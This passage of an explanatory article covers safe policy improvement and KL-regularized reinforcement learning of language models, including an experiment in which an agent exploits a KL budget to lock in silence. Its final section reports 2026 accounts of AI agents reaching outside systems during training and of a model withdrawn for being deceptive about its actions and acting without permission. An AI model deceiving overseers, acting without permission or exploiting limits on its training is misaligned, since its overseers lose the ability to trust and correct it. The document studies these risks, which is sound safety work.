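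Knowledge of the task can also reduce the amount of data needed. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider tasks in which the same unknown probability applies in many places, such as the chance of slipping on any square of a frozen lake. If the agent has taken four steps on each of 25 equally slippery squares, it can treat them as 100 observations of one probability. Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy whatever the probabilities are, so the agent needs no data on them. In their experiments, these techniques together cut the data required by several orders of magnitude, with the same guarantee. However, the designer must know which probabilities are the same, and a mistake would invalidate the guarantee.

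Sometimes the baseline policy can't be written down because people made the recorded decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) handles this case by estimating the baseline's action probabilities from the data. Simão reports that a formal guarantee is still possible.

All these proofs concern tasks with finitely many states, but a helicopter's twelve state variables are continuous. Dividing each into only ten ranges would give a trillion states. *Deep SPI* (2025) pursues safe policy improvement through learned models of the environment. Scholl and colleagues call the extension to continuous tasks perhaps the most important direction for future work.

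### Higher returns with more crashes

Even with a perfect guarantee that the expected return won't fall, the crash rate can still rise. In the motor example, a search that starts at θ = 0 and takes steps small enough for Papini and colleagues' guarantee to hold increases the expected reward with every update, while the crash rate rises about 500-fold.

A floor on the return does limit crashes to some extent. In the earlier comparison of two policies, a crash deducted 100 points, and policy B matched policy A's return of 50 while crashing on one flight in ten. If no policy can earn more than B's 60 points before deductions, a floor of 50 limits the crash rate to 10%. If the guarantee allows a shortfall of 8 points, the limit rises to 18%.

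With a penalty of 1,000 and the same data, the limit would be about 9%. The shortfall in SPIBB's theorem is proportional to V_max, which grows roughly in line with the penalty, so the shortfall would rise from 8 to about 80 and the limit would be (10 + 80)/1,000. If the shortfall were still 8, the limit would fall to 1.8%. However large the penalty, the limit never falls below 8% unless the learner has more data.

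A count threshold can also miss rare crashes. If an action destroys the helicopter 1% of the time and the data contain eleven trials of it, there is a 90% chance that none of them ended in a crash. With a threshold of 10, the value Laroche and colleagues used in their random tasks, SPIBB could then switch from taking this action occasionally to taking it every time.

Where the counts are low, the new policy copies the baseline's action probabilities, even for harmful actions. If the third action in the worked example sometimes wrecks the machine, SPIBB still takes it 10% of the time. More generally, a new policy that wrecks one helicopter in a hundred passes any test against a baseline that does the same. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) criticizes SPIBB for assuming that the baseline is safe and for guaranteeing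 only an approximate improvement on it.

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes safe optimisation as maximising an objective f while keeping one or more safety functions above set thresholds. The objective and the safety function can be the same, as in a guarantee of no lower return. But if the danger is a crash, the designer needs a separate safety function for crashes.

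*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), a successor of SPIBB, requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each of several objectives in every state, according to the estimated advantages. One objective could be the number of crashes. SNPL similarly separates a goal from "guardrail" outcomes, all of which must pass their tests. A designer could use these methods to stop a policy from crashing more often in order to go faster, but if the standard comes from the baseline, the new policy may still crash as often as the baseline does.

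Galesloot and colleagues set an absolute standard instead. They combine SPIBB with a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. From the data, the program calculates a range for the probability of each transition. For each action, it then calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst values in those ranges and that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this chance is below a threshold. In most of their experiments on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

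The shield evaluates each state separately, without counting risks already taken, which keeps the calculation manageable. With a threshold of 95%, it could let an agent take an action with a 4% risk in each of ten successive states, for a total risk of 34%.

Ruling out rare disasters also takes a lot of data. Galesloot and colleagues calculate their ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. In a task with 1,600 possible transitions and 90% confidence overall, 1,000 trials of an action in one state leave a margin of about 7 percentage points on each probability. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes about 5 million trials. They note that other statistical methods may give tighter ranges. An exact calculation for an event that has never occurred, such as a crash, would need only about 10,000 trials, but they would all have to be of the same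 action in the same state, without a crash.

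## Does a trusted starting model make reinforcement learning of language models safer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are probably now the most common application of policy search that starts from an existing policy. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token. An episode is one answer, or a longer task in which the model also runs programs and reads their output. A bad answer often does no lasting harm, but a model that can delete files or send payments works in a risky domain.

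Developers build the starting policy by pretraining a network to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then instruction tuning it to predict good answers to requests. Both steps are a form of behavioural cloning, with the people who wrote the text as teachers. The developers then improve the policy with a policy gradient method such as PPO or GRPO. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead of learning a value function. The reward might be 1 for a correct answer to a maths question, or a score from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer.

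### A penalty for moving away

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. They then maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where x is a complete answer drawn from the new policy π, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. SPIBB holds a new policy to its baseline only where data are thin, whereas this penalty applies everywhere.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this objective aims at. The best possible policy is

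π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. In Bayesian terms, the starting model is the prior belief about which answer to give, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

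Like the REPS update, this formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. But language models normally give every token some small probability, so the formula completely rules out almost no answers.

The remaining protection depends heavily on β. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the starting model and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. The best policy gives the harmful answer about 0.015% of the time with β = 0.2, 2.2% with β = 0.1, and 99.8% with β = 0.05.

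Real training may never get that far, because the model learns only from answers it produces. A one-in-a-million answer has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples. However, training can reach a rare behaviour in stages if each stage gets slightly more reward than the last, and then the early samples are a poor guide to where training will end.

The penalty may also add less than expected. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved the same distance from the starting model. It cites a finding that the penalties increase the imperfect reward used in training but bring no extra gain in the reward the designers wanted.

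PPO's limit on each update doesn't replace the penalty, because it only restricts how far the policy moves from the previous policy. In the earlier motor example, the divergence grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved, so 100 updates in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.02, would leave the policy at a divergence of 200 from its start.

### How far does training move the model?

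In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning can keep a model fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, to answer maths questions, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

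The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on older skills, such as programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older skills almost intact, whereas fine-tuning damaged them. The difference was largest in maths.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of this forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. A curve based on this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models.

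In the digit experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to what the starting network already produced. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So the benefit seems to come from staying close to the starting model, which other methods can also do. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning stays close because it reinforces answers the model already gives fairly often, while fine-tuning may force it to copy answers it would hardly ever give.

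This is useful evidence about keeping old behaviour, but weaker evidence about avoiding new behaviour. KL(π₀‖π) is the reverse of the usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), so it averages over what the starting model does. If training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one half, KL(π₀‖π) is only about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while KL(π‖π₀) is about 6.2.

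*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a more recent paper, disputes parts of the explanation. It also found that fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But in a simplified model with normal distributions, reinforcement learning could cause more forgetting when the starting policy had a single peak. It caused less when the starting policy had several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model.

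*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns from another. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than whether the learner trained on its own outputs. When the researchers penalised forward KL divergence, KL(teacher‖learner), lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting while accuracy stayed about the same. At equal learning rates, learners that trained on outputs other than their own forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. Distillation isn't reinforcement learning, so these findings don't overturn the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, but they suggest that training on a model's own outputs is not enough to explain those results.

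A more serious problem for safety is that common methods such as GRPO measure the divergence only on the current task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how much a model's return on an old task can fall, but the bound depends on the divergence over text from that old task. Measuring divergence on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. A model in training on maths could therefore stay close to its starting policy on maths questions while changing how it responds to a request for help with a poison.

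*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links distance to safety more directly. The researchers fine-tuned several models on school maths problems, using milder and more aggressive settings, and found that both safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models diverged further from the starting model. Larger models lost less. Staying close to the starting model therefore seems to preserve the safe habits it already has.

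### Does training add abilities?

Developers can learn something about the dangers in advance by sampling the starting model many times if reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent. Those samples are less informative if it creates new abilities.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models. This measure counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had many.

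In an invented example, a starting model solves one problem on half of its attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. With 200 attempts at the second problem, however, the starting model has a 98% chance of solving it at least once, while the trained model has no chance.

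Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning abilities of trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". They limit this conclusion to the methods of the time, which rewarded answers that a program could check. They suggest that the cause may be poor exploration or a lack of tasks in which the model interacts with its surroundings over several turns.

Others have since argued that training can go further. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer on a wide range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. They penalized divergence from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference with a recent version of the model being trained. This lets training continue to make progress, but the penalty then no longer limits the distance from the original model.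 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model, using a curriculum (a planned order of training tasks).

A few hundred attempts are too few to rule out that the starting model already had a rare behaviour. If it does something once in 10,000 answers, 200 attempts have only a 2% chance of revealing it. For someone worried about harm, it makes little practical difference whether training created an ability or the ability was already there but too rare for anyone to have seen.

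Evolution strategies are another way to fine-tune a starting model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used them on language models with billions of parameters, with about 30 altered copies of the model per update. On a task that rewarded short answers, they reported a better balance between reward and divergence from the starting model than GRPO achieved, even though their objective had no KL penalty. This is encouraging, but it is only one simple task, and nothing in the method itself keeps the model's behaviour close to the starting model's.

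### Limiting harm by a fixed factor

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which give a clearer guarantee than a KL limit. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the starting policy's probability. It then chooses among these in proportion to their original probabilities. Each action that survives becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. Therefore

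expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the starting policy) / q

If the starting policy causes a harm of size 1 in one of 10,000 episodes and q = 0.01, the limit is one in 100, even if the reward strongly favours the harmful action. Drawing 100 answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward is simpler and gives nearly the same protection. A harmful answer can be chosen only if at least one of the 100 is harmful, and the probability of that is just under 1%.

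The factor applies to complete episodes. A fixed factor for each token would compound over a long answer, as a factor for each step would over a helicopter flight. The limit is also only as accurate as the estimate of the starting policy's harm rate. Being 95% confident that this rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 episodes without harm, drawn from the conditions the model will face.

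A KL budget protects against rare behaviour much less than a quantilizer does. The quantilizer above has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its starting policy. A policy constrained only by a budget of 4.6 nats could cause the same harm in about 57% of episodes, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

In general, raising a behaviour from probability ε to probability p costs at least

p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

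This grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so making it a thousand times as rare adds only a few nats.

| Probability under the starting model | Cost to reach half of episodes | Cost to reach every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

In a 1,000-token answer, 6.2 nats averages about 0.006 nats per token. Averaging over requests can hide the change further. If the change affects only one request in a hundred, the average is about 0.06 nats per answer.

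The penalty version can do better, at least in theory. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy π* makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. A β of about 0.22 gives roughly the same factor of 100 as the quantilizer. With β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, so the limit gives no protection against a one-in-a-million harm.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

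These limits all compare the new policy with the starting model, which only imitates the people whose behaviour the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the starting model and those people can make the KL limit ineffective.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action, while an otherwise good imitation takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitation is only about 0.005. A new policy that matches the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does. Training an imitator makes only the divergence of the person from the imitation small.

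Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses every computer program that could explain the person's behaviour. It gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then adjusts these weights as it receives data on the person's behaviour.

For every program that describes the person, there is another that gives the same predictions until some event E, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the highest reward. If E has never happened, no record of the person's behaviour can count against this second program. It therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first program's weight, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe it:

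Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward, E is the event, v is the reward level the policy must exceed, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigns to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search and the switch.

Once E happens, an agent can follow the second program. Switching adds KL divergence, which Cohen and colleagues bound by Δ/log 2, and the agent can then pursue nearly the highest reward. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved. More demonstrations help only by making the simplest event that has never happened harder to describe, and they prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

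The theorem doesn't show that a small budget would fail in practice. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 1,400 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. But over 10 million tokens, that is only 0.00014 nats per token, so a per-token limit that looks strict may still leave room for the switch. The theorem also assumes an imitator that nobody could build, and a near-maximal reward is dangerous only if the reward is badly specified.

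Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with the unmodified Mixtral, which played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward for more positive ones. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. They trained the agent with PPO and designed its network so that its divergence from Mixtral over a whole episode could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats. A constant penalty on divergence had not worked, because it either became too weak once the agent found a good strategy or stopped the agent from learning at all.

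With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing, which filled the episode with neutral rewards. The agent used most of its nats early, to establish silence as the pattern of the conversation. After that, Mixtral itself would predict silence, so staying silent used few nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

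With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

They also found that longer conversations did not weaken the effect. At 20 nats, empty responses were more frequent in longer episodes because more of the conversation came after the switch. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

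The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use a modest budget to lock in a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The test was small, with three agents per budget after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little, and the resulting behaviour was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's link between simplicity and high reward, because the agents' silence was simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

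As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If three such models give deleting a file probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0, it uses 0. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that using several networks together might be a start, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

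An imitator can also be too confident about unfamiliar states. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes policies that choose continuous actions from a normal distribution. Far from the demonstrations, the imitator's standard deviation can shrink towards zero. If it falls to 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in the mean gives a KL divergence of 5,000. The KL penalty then pushes the learner to repeat the imitator's guess in states the demonstrations don't cover. The penalty is therefore useful only where the imitator is about as uncertain as it should be.

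### Protections outside the model

In 2026, AI agents in training and testing reached outside systems, and OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August. A second pause began in September and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

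OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes press reports that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. That plan makes sense only if the later training strongly affects whether the final model is safe.

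On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in such industries.

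The proposed documentation covers how training shapes the model's behaviour and how developers contain and monitor the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, among other measures, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

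They also give people ways to stop a run. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically. These measures can catch a harmful change whether or not the model is still close to its starting point in KL divergence, provided the monitoring recognises it.

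OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it relies heavily on containment during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend. Outside checks are still limited. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

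In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but objects that the assessors will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
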